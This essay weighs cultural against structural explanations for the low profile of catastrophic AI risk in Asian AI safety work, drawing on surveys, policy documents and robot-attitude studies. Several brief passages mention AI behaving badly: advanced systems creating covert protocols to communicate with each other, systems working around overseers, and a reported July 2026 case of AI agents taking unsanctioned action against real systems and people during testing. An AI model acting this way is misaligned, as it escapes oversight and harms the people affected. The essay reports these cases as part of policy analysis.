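# Cultural and structural explanations for the low profile of catastrophic AI risk in Asian AI safety work

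## What is to be explained, and what each explanation predicts

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety studies how AI systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. In Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and their neighbours, most work under that name concerns the reliability, fairness, misuse and testing of systems already in use. Catastrophic risk gets less attention there than in London or San Francisco. Some observers explain this difference by culture, meaning widely shared values, beliefs or stories. Others explain it by structure, meaning position and incentives in industry, funding, institutions and diplomacy.

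### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, lasting social collapse or an irreversible loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Responsible AI instead focuses on the fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability and accountability of systems that organisations have already deployed. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) draws a similar line between "catastrophic" and "societal" risks, and counts job losses and misinformation as societal. It defines catastrophic risks as low-probability, a forecast that many people who work on the problem would dispute.

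"AI safety" can refer mainly to work on catastrophic risk or to work on a wider range of harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a "Catastrophic Conception", as old as the phrase itself, on which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems, and argues that this boundary is too sharp. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares AI safety papers with AI ethics papers. It finds words for catastrophic risk only in the safety papers, while effects on labour and the environment feature far more in the ethics papers. A country whose researchers trained in AI ethics will therefore look unconcerned about catastrophic risk, even if those researchers privately worry about it.

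A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest current capability. Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers use the computing power spent on training as a stand-in. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies that threshold and finds that no developer headquartered in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India or Taiwan had crossed it by 30 July 2026. This finding relies on outside estimates of training compute, so it is less certain than the precise threshold suggests.

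They call such places "AI middle powers". In diplomacy, the older and broader term "middle power" means a state with real diplomatic or industrial influence that cannot set the terms alone, as the United States or China sometimes can. International relations scholars still disagree about which states qualify.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The first three opened in Britain, the United States and Japan in 2023 and 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical bodies without regulatory powers. Effective altruism is a movement whose members direct their money and careers to where they think they can do the most good. Its donors were early funders of work on catastrophic AI risk, and many of them accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run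 future is a leading moral priority.

### The pattern

In November 2025, for example, India's government released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee that the electronics and information technology ministry had appointed. The committee sorted the risks of AI into six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. It gave loss of control one line in that list, saying it "could disrupt public order and safety". It returned to the subject twice and raised the possibility that advanced systems might create covert protocols for communicating with each other. Its main remedies are human review or override of outputs at critical points and, where machines act too fast for that, circuit breakers like those in algorithmic trading. These remedies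 would work better against a system that makes mistakes than against one that works around its overseers.

Loss of control also drops out of the risks listed in some official summaries of the text. The committee's own ten-point overview leaves it out of the general list of risks. So does a December 2025 summary by the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), which gives bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as its examples. The bureau's longer summary from February, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists it fifth. "Innovation over Restraint" is one of the committee's seven guiding principles, and the committee sees no present need for a separate AI law. The guidelines do cover loss of control, but only marginally.

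Much writing about Southeast Asia has the same emphasis, even when it is about frontier AI. For example, *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) concentrates on terrorist groups, cyber-espionage by states, and scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos.

The pattern also appears outside Asia. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of African national AI strategies, finds uneven attention to safety, mostly to near-term risks, under what it calls a "catch-up imperative". Schwab and colleagues map twenty jurisdictions, including European ones, and find that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Prohibitions in these jurisdictions target uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities. Part of what looks Asian may therefore be typical of places that do not build the strongest models. If so,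 the few countries where catastrophic risk is prominent are the ones that need a special explanation.

### Why "Asia" is a poor unit

Commentators write about a single Asian view. A writer in Asia Times, reporting on the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, described one practical approach across the region and included Australia in it.

The region contains one of the world's two leading producers of AI and many countries that produce almost none. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and account for all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which draws on an index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Wealth and state capacity vary as much. Chua and colleagues note that Singapore came eleventh in the world on the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, while Laos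 and Myanmar fell in the bottom 15 per cent. Myanmar is in a civil war and Timor-Leste is still building basic services, so explaining why neither has a programme on loss of control should not require a theory of Asian values.

Asian countries also differ in their politics and their access to international discussion. China wrote some of the earliest binding rules on generative AI and steers the technology towards the state's political values, whereas Japan has turned to what Melbourne Asia Review's *How governments in Asia juggle the pros and cons of AI* calls a "light touch". Singapore chaired a session at the first global AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but Thailand and Vietnam were absent. Comparisons between named countries can make use of these differences, which an average across Asia hides.

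### Low in what sense

A low profile could mean that the public does not worry about catastrophic AI risk, that experts are not concerned about it, or that institutions give it little attention or funding, and one of these can be true without the others.

Surveys measure public worry, and their results depend heavily on the wording. News coverage measures salience, meaning how prominent an issue is in research, policy and public debate. A low profile is relative, since catastrophic risk was a minority subject before the incidents of 2026 even in North America, which hosts most frontier labs. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7 per cent of the sampled North American coverage of AI and 9.0 per cent of the European coverage, while societal risks appeared in 50.9 per cent of the North American coverage.

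Institutional practice can lag well behind expert concern, as it did in China as of late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a compilation of public statements in which leaders in both China and the United States express fear of losing control of AI. The same paper reports that Chinese labs knew of American-style tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them.

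Budgets can also overstate attention to catastrophic risk, because money marked "AI safety" may fund little or no work on it. Koskinen's *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* describes existential risk from AI as "almost unheard of" among Japanese politicians and the general public. Yet Japan's safety institute received ¥8.8 billion, about $56 million, in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. According to Koskinen, the institute has published guides to evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) but no evaluations of frontier models. Koskinen is an interested party, as the director of a volunteer group in Tokyo that is short of money, but the general point about budgets still holds.

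### Levels and changes

Why catastrophic AI risk has low salience in a country and why its salience rises in a particular year are separate questions. If Japanese beliefs about machines were the same in 2026 as in 2023, they might explain why salience started low in Japan, but they could not by themselves explain a rise between those years. They could still affect the size of the rise, since two countries may respond differently to the same shock because of what people there already believed. The arrival of a grant may explain a rise, but it does not explain why nobody in the country had raised money before.

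Ajay, a research engineer at an AI governance company in Tokyo, reports that the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" first entered the Philippine congressional record in a measure called HR 971, through a legislative researcher who had been through a training programme in AI governance. This change is traceable, but it is weak evidence about the level of attention to catastrophic risk in the Philippines, because one person can put a phrase into one document.

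The profile of catastrophic risk can also fall. Britain, whose institute served as the model for others, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) interprets the change as a narrowing from broad AI safety to national security. The gap between Britain and a country whose approach stayed the same would therefore have shrunk that year.

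### The predictions

An explanation is post hoc when its supporters fit it to a known outcome and could as easily have fitted it to the opposite one. Cultural explanations are especially prone to this. Koskinen remarks that Japanese culture tends to value safety and caution with technology, and is also techno-optimistic and interested in machine consciousness. Caution would explain high concern and optimism would explain low concern, so culture could explain either outcome. Supporters can avoid this by stating in advance when, where and among whom they expect concern to grow.

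| Explanation | When salience should rise | Where, and among whom | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture: shared values, beliefs or stories make catastrophe seem remote or unimportant | Slowly, over decades | Similar levels in countries that share the trait; the attitude persists in people who move abroad | A sharp rise within a year or two; emigrants who soon think like their new colleagues |
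| Distance from frontier labs: few people build the strongest models or know those who do | When a country's own models near the frontier, or an incident reaches it | Engineers, companies and technical agencies first | Strong home-built models, or a serious local incident, and no response |
| Funding: little effective-altruist or longtermist money has arrived | After grants and training programmes arrive | Independent researchers and non-profit groups first | Growth that precedes the money; money that produces no growth |
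| Catch-up economics: governments put closing the technological gap first | Testing and standards grow as firms adopt AI; rules that slow development do not | Countries behind the frontier, in Asia or elsewhere | A government that is still catching up and imposes costly limits on its own developers |
| Middle-power diplomacy: frontier safety offers a state a seat at the table | Around summits and diplomatic openings | Ministries and official institutes, with little echo in universities or the public | Growth with no diplomatic occasion; work that continues after the occasion has passed |

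Some of these predictions are still too vague to test. For example, it is unclear what it takes for an incident to "reach" a country. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's institute and two frontier developers each disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The news was available everywhere at once. If news is enough, concern should have risen across the region together, but if it takes local victims or a local developer, concern should have risen unevenly.

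A closely related alternative to the funding explanation is that some countries lack a clear research strategy. Ajay argues that money changes nothing without one, and that Japan has none while Singapore and the Philippines have found theirs. If so, grants to Japan should achieve little.

Catch-up economics, unlike the other explanations, concerns the kind of activity more than the amount. According to Chua and colleagues, officials in Southeast Asia have limited time and see the economic promise of AI as fairly certain but the science of safety as unsettled, so they put safety policy second. Such officials could still set up a testing institute, but diplomacy would also lead them to do so. Timing can help to separate the two explanations. Japan, South Korea and Singapore all belong to the international network of safety institutes, as *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) records,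 and that network has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing. If diplomacy drove the Asian institutes, their frontier work should decline as the network weakens. If they mainly served domestic firms, as catch-up economics suggests, they should carry on, with an agenda that suits those firms.

The explanations are compatible, and some combination of them is probably the most likely answer. Proximity might prompt concern, funding might determine whether anyone has a paid job in which to act on it, and culture might influence the words people use to express it.

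Statistical analysis will not determine how much each explanation contributes. Schwab and colleagues cover five jurisdictions in East, South and Southeast Asia. A model with a constant and one coefficient for each of five explanations has six adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any five observations exactly. Adding China and the rest of Southeast Asia gives more cases, but they are not independent. Japan's institute drew heavily on Britain's example, according to Araujo and colleagues, and Singapore repurposed an existing body along similar lines. Better evidence comes from the order of events within each country, including whether the strong AI model, the grant or the summit came first.

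## The case for a cultural explanation

People who attribute the low profile of catastrophic risk to culture often start from their own experience. They know colleagues who have heard the arguments, and may even accept them, but do not find it natural to raise the subject. They propose several mechanisms, some with much better evidence than others.

### Machines as companions

The best-known proposed mechanism is that East Asian traditions encourage people to picture machines as companions, or as fellow inhabitants of a shared world, rather than as rivals. On this account, people are more likely to ask how to get along with a very capable machine than whether humans can keep it under control.

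Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, give the fullest academic version of the cultural explanation. Early societies in both East and West were probably animist, believing that spirits inhabited animals, places and objects. Buddhism and Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, kept much of this belief, while Western religion and philosophy moved towards human exceptionalism, the view that humans have minds and rights that nothing else shares. Yam and colleagues add a finding from social psychology that people favour their own group over outsiders. In a culture that draws a sharp line around humanity, machines are therefore outsiders, and a capable machine threatens people's sense of being special as well as their jobs. Popular stories reinforce the pattern. Japanese children grew up with Doraemon, a robot cat who lives with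 a family and helps its son, while American cinema produced *The Terminator*.

Cultural explanations also come from within Japan. In *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, an interview by the American think tank CSIS, Habuka suggests that Japan's ease with robots may come from animism. He asks why, if spirits live in trees and stones, they could not also live in computers. In the blog post *Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?* (2022), the writer recalls from a 1988 book by Frederik Schodt that Japanese factories once held Shinto ceremonies to welcome new industrial robots to the assembly line.

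The Confucian version doesn't rely on spirits, so it extends more easily to China and Korea. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes the Confucian view of a person as a node in a network of relationships, who becomes fully human by filling roles such as child, parent or friend. People who think this way may accept a robot that fills a role well. The same idea can also count against robots. Yam and colleagues suggest that Asians may reject robot carers in nursing homes, because looking after ageing parents is a child's duty.

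A more ambitious claim is that stories of extinction by machine come from Western religion. The blogger quotes an essay by Joi Ito, who connects Western wariness of robots with religion and with industrial-scale slavery. Slave owners feared that the people they oppressed would overthrow them, and Ito wonders whether this fear is "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian". This could explain why so many Western stories feature a manufactured servant that rebels against its maker. It explains much less about the modern argument for catastrophic risk, which concerns the goals and abilities of AI systems and needs no religious premise. Ito also remembers the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* for its happy merging of humans and machines, but the story takes place after a disaster that has killed about half of humanity. Japanese audiences do have stories about extinction, so the claim would have to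 be that machines are seldom the villains in them.

### Technology as the means of survival

Another account, from a comment quoted by the same blogger, starts from the nineteenth century. The commenter admits to being no expert and to speculating. In this account, Europeans imagined artificial people long before anyone could build them, and their fear of losing work to machines grew into a fear of losing everything to a superior race of machines. Modern machines reached East Asia along with European power. People there feared the foreigners and saw the machines as a way to resist them, since European guns worked just as well in Japanese or Chinese hands. A society that remembers this would worry most about adopting a technology too slowly.

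This reading fits Japan and China better than India or Singapore, which Britain ruled directly. It also predicts that fear would be directed at foreigners who own better machines, which would make AI sovereignty a natural subject and loss of control an odd one.

The present-day version concerns population. Habuka says that an ageing society and a shortage of workers have made AI essential for keeping up productivity. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (Frimpong, 2024) describes Japan as seeing AI as an extension of human labour and worrying little about losing jobs to it. But a shrinking workforce would give any government a reason to want robots, whatever its people remembered. According to Yam and colleagues, the Japanese government promoted social robots for this reason, and the mass media supported this with friendly stories. Some of what looks like culture may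 therefore result from industrial policy.

### Trust in the state

People who trust their government to regulate a dangerous technology have less reason to campaign about it themselves. They may see AI, like medicines or aircraft, as something for a ministry to deal with. On this account, few people in a high-trust country would found a non-profit or leave a job to work on catastrophic risk.

Frimpong reports that people in societies with higher institutional trust fear the consequences of AI less. This is weak support for a cultural explanation, because his paper is a preprint reviewing other people's work, and some of the research he cites concerns online government services. He also cites research by Zhang and Kim suggesting that trust depends on how well a government performs, including on corruption. If so, institutions partly shape trust, and it can change within a few years.

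A distinctive prediction of the public trust explanation is that the public will say little about catastrophic AI risk while officials work on it. Where officials also ignore loss of control, public trust cannot be the whole explanation, and may explain only why nobody pressed them.

### Practical work and speculative argument

The last mechanism is professional reputation. Advocates often argue from general premises about intelligence and goals to a catastrophe that may be improbable, then ask for urgent action. Listeners who prefer to reason from particular cases want to know which system, users and rules are involved. They might find it easier to act on a high probability of social disruption than on a low probability of extinction. Among such listeners, a researcher gains more credit for a working test of a medical chatbot than for an essay on superintelligence.

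Hierarchy could strengthen the effect. Japanese has a word, *sontaku*, for guessing what a superior wants and complying before being asked. A junior researcher who suspects that the head of the laboratory finds talk of extinction embarrassing may keep quiet without being told to. The introduction to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* also attributes the Japanese government's preference for flexible, non-binding rules to the country's culture and social background.

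Universities and companies nearly everywhere reward practical results, and for years many American computer scientists also thought that talk of extinction was unserious. A preference for practical work can therefore explain the low profile of catastrophic risk in Asia only if Asian institutions penalise speculation more than American ones do. That is plausible, but the experiments and surveys on culture and AI have measured ordinary people's attitudes to machines, not researchers' professional standing.

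### What the experiments and surveys measured

Psychologists have studied the companion idea far more than the other mechanisms. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people. They started from two models of the self, an independent one in which a person acts on an inert environment and an interdependent one in which the person and the environment shape each other. In a pilot study, 373 people chose their ideal from seven pictures of arrows between a person and the environment, numbered from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the reverse). The average choice was 3.62 among the Chinese and 4.47 among the European Americans.

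In the main study, 348 people each read about one of six imagined systems, such as a home manager, a teaching assistant or a monitor for endangered wildlife. They rated how important it was to control the system and to feel connected with it. They also made nine either/or choices about their ideal AI, such as whether it should have emotions or autonomy. Ge and colleagues combined these choices into a score for the AI's "capacities to influence".

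| Measure | Chinese | African American | European American | Variation that group membership accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.08 | 4.21 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.13 | 2.61 | 17% |
| Preferred capacities to influence (1–2) | 1.68 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 33% |

The smallest effect was on control, the measure that matters most for catastrophic risk. The gap between Chinese and European American respondents was about half a standard deviation, and the Chinese average was still well above the middle of the scale. The differences were larger on the either/or questions. Ge and colleagues scored the two options 1 and 2, so the share choosing each can be calculated from the averages. About 76 per cent of Chinese respondents wanted their ideal AI to have autonomy, against 28 per cent of European Americans. About 52 per cent of Chinese respondents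 preferred an AI that deals with people on its own terms, against 20 per cent in each American group.

That last question comes closer to loss of control than anything else in the survey, but it is still a very different question. Ge and colleagues did not ask about catastrophe, and a person who would give a teaching assistant some independence might be horrified by a system that nobody could switch off. The samples also differed. The Chinese respondents were younger, better off by national standards and mostly male, although the differences between groups remained after controlling for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The survey included nobody from Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India.

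The African American results may be the most useful for the cultural case, because distance from frontier labs cannot explain them. African Americans live in the same country as European Americans, under the same national laws and equally close to the leading AI companies, but they cared more about connection with AI. The difference held after the same controls.

PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* summarises research by Folk, Wu and Heine on attitudes to social chatbots. Their first study used 675 students of East Asian or European descent at a Canadian university. The second used 984 adults in the United States, Japan and China, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before analysing the data. Participants rated how much they would enjoy a conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. They then read a text message exchange, which the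 researchers described to some as a chat with a machine and to others as a chat with a human.

Both groups of students preferred a friend to a chatbot, by 1.60 standard deviations among those of East Asian descent and 2.85 among those of European descent. In the second study, Chinese adults expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Americans also approved of the text exchange 0.60 standard deviations less when they thought one side was a chatbot. The gap among Chinese participants was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

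The Japanese results were less clear. Japanese adults expected to enjoy chatbots more than Americans did, relative to human company, but both groups rated an exchange with a chatbot below one with a person by about the same amount. Japanese adults also found the exchange more unnerving than Americans did, whether they thought the partner was a machine or a person.

Anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit machines with human qualities, explained part of the difference in expected enjoyment. Folk, Wu and Heine did not measure views on catastrophe, and anthropomorphism is a doubtful guide to them, because someone who believes that a machine has a mind may enjoy its company more but may also suspect it of having plans. East Asian students born in Canada expected to enjoy a chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation less than those born elsewhere. This is consistent with a learned attitude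 and suggests that the attitude can weaken within a generation.

The review by Yam and colleagues covers robots and algorithms, and its cross-cultural findings conflict. In one experiment, German participants liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did. Other researchers have found the reverse pattern between East and West, which does not fit the popular image of a robot-loving Japan. The result most relevant to danger comes from a 2009 study by MacDorman and colleagues, in which both Japanese and American participants associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans slightly more strongly. Yam and colleagues say most of the mechanisms they propose remain untested.

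Newer work has not settled the matter. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested a more humanlike AI with people in several countries. Brazilians trusted it more and were more inclined to see it as a friend, while Japanese participants trusted it less, were less inclined to see it as a friend and were less likely to want to use it again. The Japanese result is hard to reconcile with a simple companion theory, at least for Japan. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, compared about a million social media posts and found that Chinese users were warmer towards such systems than American users, who were more ambivalent.

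Some differences that look cultural have other possible causes. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* covers a 48-country study in which participants imagined having an AI as their boss. East Asians were mostly trusting, while Europeans and North Americans were worried or neutral. The same review reports that Japanese people feared losing their jobs to AI less than Swedes did. The suggested reason is that Japanese employers are less inclined to replace workers with machines. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites research by Wang in which gender, age and education strongly predicted attitudes to AI and national culture played a secondary part. It also reports that few studies directly compare what people in different cultures want from AI.

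### How insiders explain the pattern

Hiroshi Yamakawa, a University of Tokyo researcher who directs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), has listed eight reasons why Japan tends to be passive in discussions of existential risk. He calls four of them cultural, two cognitive or psychological, and two international. Sorting the reasons by whether they depend on shared values or on position and incentives gives a different split.

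| Reason | Yamakawa's heading | Cultural or structural |
|---|---|---|
| A wish to coexist and prosper with AI, drawn from polytheism and friendly anime robots | Cultural | Cultural |
| *Sontaku*, which discourages people from pointing out risks | Cultural | Both: a shared norm that is stronger where superiors control careers |
| A preference for specific situations over abstract discussion | Cultural | Cultural |
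| "Agile governance", which stresses flexible responses and delays long-term measures | Cultural | Mostly structural: a policy that ministries could change |
| Little awareness of how fast AI is advancing towards human-level general ability | Cognitive | Structural: few people work near the frontier |
| Risks so large that they do not feel real | Cognitive | Neither: people in most countries share the difficulty |
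| Discussion that takes place mainly in English | International | Structural |
| Low expectations of Japan abroad, given its limited presence in the field | International | Structural |

Only two of Yamakawa's eight reasons are plainly cultural. A defender of the cultural explanation could fairly count agile governance as a third, since a country's way of making rules may grow out of older habits. Language is part of culture in the ordinary sense, but the language barrier Yamakawa describes limits access to information, and machine translation can lower it without changing anyone's values. He does not say how much weight each reason carries.

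Other insiders put more weight on a lack of information. *AI Safety in Japan Has Deeper Problems Than Capital*, whose writer teaches technical AI safety to more than twenty students in Tokyo, says that until recently the biggest hurdle in Asian middle powers was a lack of awareness and of common technical knowledge. Koskinen similarly complains that there is too little Japanese-language material for politicians, many of whom are willing to learn. He believes that Japan's mixture of caution and optimism could be turned towards AI safety "with relatively small effort compared to most Western countries", which would make Japanese culture an unused asset. Both writers have a stake in persuasion working, so they may be inclined to favour this explanation.

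### Which risks seem natural to discuss

The cultural explanation is most convincing when limited to the claim that culture determines which risks seem natural to talk about, even where incentives are the same. Money, access to frontier labs and diplomacy can still largely determine how much work a country does on catastrophic risk. Suppose that two researchers, one in San Francisco and one in Tokyo, have equal salaries, access to the same models and the same news of an AI system acting without permission. On this account, the researcher in San Francisco would ask how to stop it from happening again, while the one in Tokyo would ask how people and such systems could live together. They may be equally worried, but over ten years they would write different papers, teach different courses and advise their governments differently.

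Some Japanese work fits this description. Shoka Kadoi, writing on LessWrong, an English-language forum on AI risk, connects a "Japanese animistic and polytheistic cultural background" with the question of how humanity and artificial general intelligence can "coexist and co-prosper". Yamakawa and two other ALIGN board members, Yusuke Hayashi and Yoshinori Okamoto, have proposed a research field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, concerned with human life after AI surpasses human abilities. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which began in Japan, describes a growing risk of advanced AI that people cannot control and presents symbiosis as a response.

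According to one reader's account of the manifesto, Yamakawa accepts that humanity could offer little to an all-powerful superintelligence, but still wants to explore how people might keep some kind of good life if control fails. Much of the English-language work on catastrophic risk focuses more on preventing loss of control than on living with it. This version of the cultural explanation is also consistent with a sudden rise in concern, because it is about the form that concern takes, not its level.

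The evidence for the cultural explanation comes from a small network in which Yamakawa is prominent, and other Japanese researchers may not share its outlook. The same reader also understands the manifesto to imply more spending on alignment and control, which many researchers in London and San Francisco want too. Culture would explain little beyond vocabulary if Japanese researchers with ample funding ran the same tests as their Western colleagues, but it would explain much more if they kept choosing to study coexistence over testing whether a model resists being shut down.

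## Objections to cultural explanations, and how to test one

People used national values to explain national outcomes long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and many of those explanations later came to look wrong. The best-known case also concerns Asia and some of the same values.

### Confucian values, before and after the boom

In the 1910s the German sociologist Max Weber asked why modern capitalism had arisen in Protestant Europe and not in China. He argued, in part, that Confucian ethics taught educated men to adapt to the world rather than remake it, and to prefer official posts to trade. By the 1980s Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore had grown at an almost unprecedented pace, and writers credited Confucian values, especially thrift, schooling and discipline. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, some commentators again faulted Confucian values, blaming loyalty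 and family ties for cronyism.

The South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang has collected older examples. An Australian engineer who toured Japanese factories in 1915, at the government's request, told his hosts that their workers seemed "a very satisfied easy-going race". *Bad Samaritans, by Ha-Joon Chang* (2009), a historian's blog post, notes that a British socialist of that era thought the Japanese too independent-minded, roughly the opposite of the later stereotype. Germans were similarly considered dull and unenterprising before they industrialised, and Chang's chapter on the subject in *Bad Samaritans* is called "Lazy Japanese and thieving Germans". In a passage in Idler's *Book of the week edible economics*, Chang disputes the American political scientist Samuel Huntington's view that culture explained much of South Korea's lead over Ghana. He objects that Huntington picked only the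 flattering parts of Confucianism.

Confucian teaching is broad enough to explain either wealth or poverty. It praises learning and thrift, but it also praises deference and ranks merchants low. A writer who knows that South Korea grew rich will cite the learning and thrift, while one who knows only the poor Korea of 1950 will cite the deference.

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that in 1950 both believers in the Confucian account and people who rejected it would have given South Korea equal chances of growth and stagnation. Each outcome is then as likely if the account is true as if it is false, so South Korea's growth should not change anyone's confidence in the account.

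Korea is also a rough control for culture. Koreans on both sides of the border shared a language and a Confucian inheritance when the Allies divided the country in 1945, but incomes in the South are now many times those in the North. The shared heritage does not explain why the South became richer.

The animist account of Japanese attitudes to AI has the same weakness. It holds that people who believe spirits can live in machines may feel at home with machines. But Shinto has violent spirits as well as kindly ones, and some of its rites exist to appease the violent ones. If Japan had led the world in research on loss of control, someone would surely have cited its belief in dangerous spirits as the reason it took dangerous machines seriously.

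### National scores and individual people

The writers on Confucianism also fell into essentialism, which means treating a group's culture as fixed, uniform and the source of its members' behaviour. The essentialist claim that Japanese researchers neglect loss of control because they are Japanese, for example, would be hard to reconcile with the work of Yamakawa, who is Japanese and has spent years on the subject.

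A cultural explanation can be hard to test even when it uses numerical scores. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, used surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries to score each nation on several dimensions of culture, including "uncertainty avoidance", which measures how uncomfortable people are with ambiguous situations. Japan scores 92 and Singapore 8. If a higher score meant more worry about AI catastrophe, the Japanese would be much more worried than Singaporeans, yet the subject had a low profile in both countries. A defender could reply that people who dislike uncertainty avoid unsettling subjects, but then any level of concern would fit the score. Hofstede also warned against reading uncertainty avoidance as fear of risk.

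Hofstede's critics object that employees of one company, IBM, cannot represent a nation, that the data are old and that nations are poor units for studying culture. Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, answers that IBM staff in different countries did similar jobs, so comparing them isolates nationality better than most samples would. He also counts more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and other measures. He partly concedes that nations are poor units, but says they are usually the only ones available. The correlations are a good reason to think that he measured something. As he acknowledges, they do not establish that culture causes the outcomes, since a hidden third factor could produce both the scores and the outcomes.

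Prediction is a harder test than correlation. In *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, McSweeney (2010) examined a case that Hofstede had used in several publications to demonstrate the predictive power of his scores. McSweeney checked the case against evidence across countries and over time and found no predictive power.

The scores also carry little information about individuals. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) reports a recalculation by Gerhart and Fang in which nationality accounts for roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the differences in people's values. Hofstede's own figure is 4.2 per cent. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, the comparable figure for how important people thought it was to control AI was 5 per cent.

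Even if nationality explains only a small share of the variation in concern, it can have a large effect on who enters a small field. Suppose that concern about AI catastrophe follows a bell curve in each of two equally large countries, and that the averages differ by 0.4 of a standard deviation. Nationality then accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between individuals. But if people take up the subject professionally only when they are at least three standard deviations above the more concerned country's average, that country will produce about four times as many specialists. The low percentages therefore do not refute the cultural explanation, though they do mean that you can infer very little about a researcher from their nationality.

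### Did the Japanese love robots?

In the 2000s, researchers began testing the popular image of Japan as a robot-loving country. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots to 467 people in seven countries, including 135 Japanese, the largest group. About half of all participants came from universities and the rest from online communities of people interested in Aibo, Sony's robot dog. They rated 14 statements from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes.

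Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots, averaging 1.49. The Japanese average was 1.75, close to the British 1.67 and more favourable than the Chinese 2.17. On robots that have or provoke emotions, the Japanese were the most negative of the seven groups, but only their difference from the Germans was statistically significant, and barely so. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the Japanese worry about the social and emotional effects of robots, but the Japanese seem fairly ordinary from these figures. The published averages are also inconsistent, because the Japanese score for interaction is lower than the score for either half of the Japanese sample, which is impossible for a simple average. This is a reason to rely on the study for little more than evidence that the Japanese were not highly enthusiastic about robots.

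*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008; printed 2009) compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. It is the source of the finding on robots and weapons that Yam and colleagues report. The study used a questionnaire and an implicit association test, in which people sort images and words by pressing one of two keys. If someone sorts faster when robots and weapons share a key than when humans and weapons do, the test counts that as a stronger association between robots and weapons. The test helps to reduce the effect of people giving the answers they think are expected.

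Since 95 per cent of the Osaka group were men, the fairest comparison is between the men at the two universities.

| Measure (men only) | Osaka | Indiana | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiences with robots | 11.8 | 7.0 | Total across five kinds of experience |
| Preference for robots over people | −1.76 | −2.23 | Negative means preferring people |
| Safety of robots | 0.02 | −0.51 | Negative means unsafe |
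| Association of robots with pleasant words | −0.40 | −0.40 | Negative means humans seem more pleasant |
| Association of robots with weapons | 0.15 | 0.23 | Positive means robots seem more weapon-like |

The Japanese academics knew robots much better and said they were slightly more comfortable with them. The gap disappeared on the pleasantness test. The weapons gap remained, in the direction a cultural explanation predicts, but it was small. MacDorman and colleagues conclude that something other than attitude better explains why Japan adopted so many robots. They suggest economic structure and government policy, but also history, religion and ideas of personal identity, so their paper only partly supports a structural explanation.

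In interviews, Japanese robotics researchers commonly told MacDorman and colleagues that Shinto animism explained Japan's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in animism. This may be the most awkward finding for the animist account. People can absorb an outlook without holding the doctrine behind it, but the researchers may also have been repeating a popular story about their country, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that the story is true.

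Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* that most research in this area has relied on questionnaires alone. The disappearing gap on pleasantness is a reason to be cautious about such results. Folk, Wu and Heine's later chatbot experiments give more support to an East Asian difference, though more clearly for China than for Japan. The robot studies weaken a premise of the companion account but do not test its conclusion.

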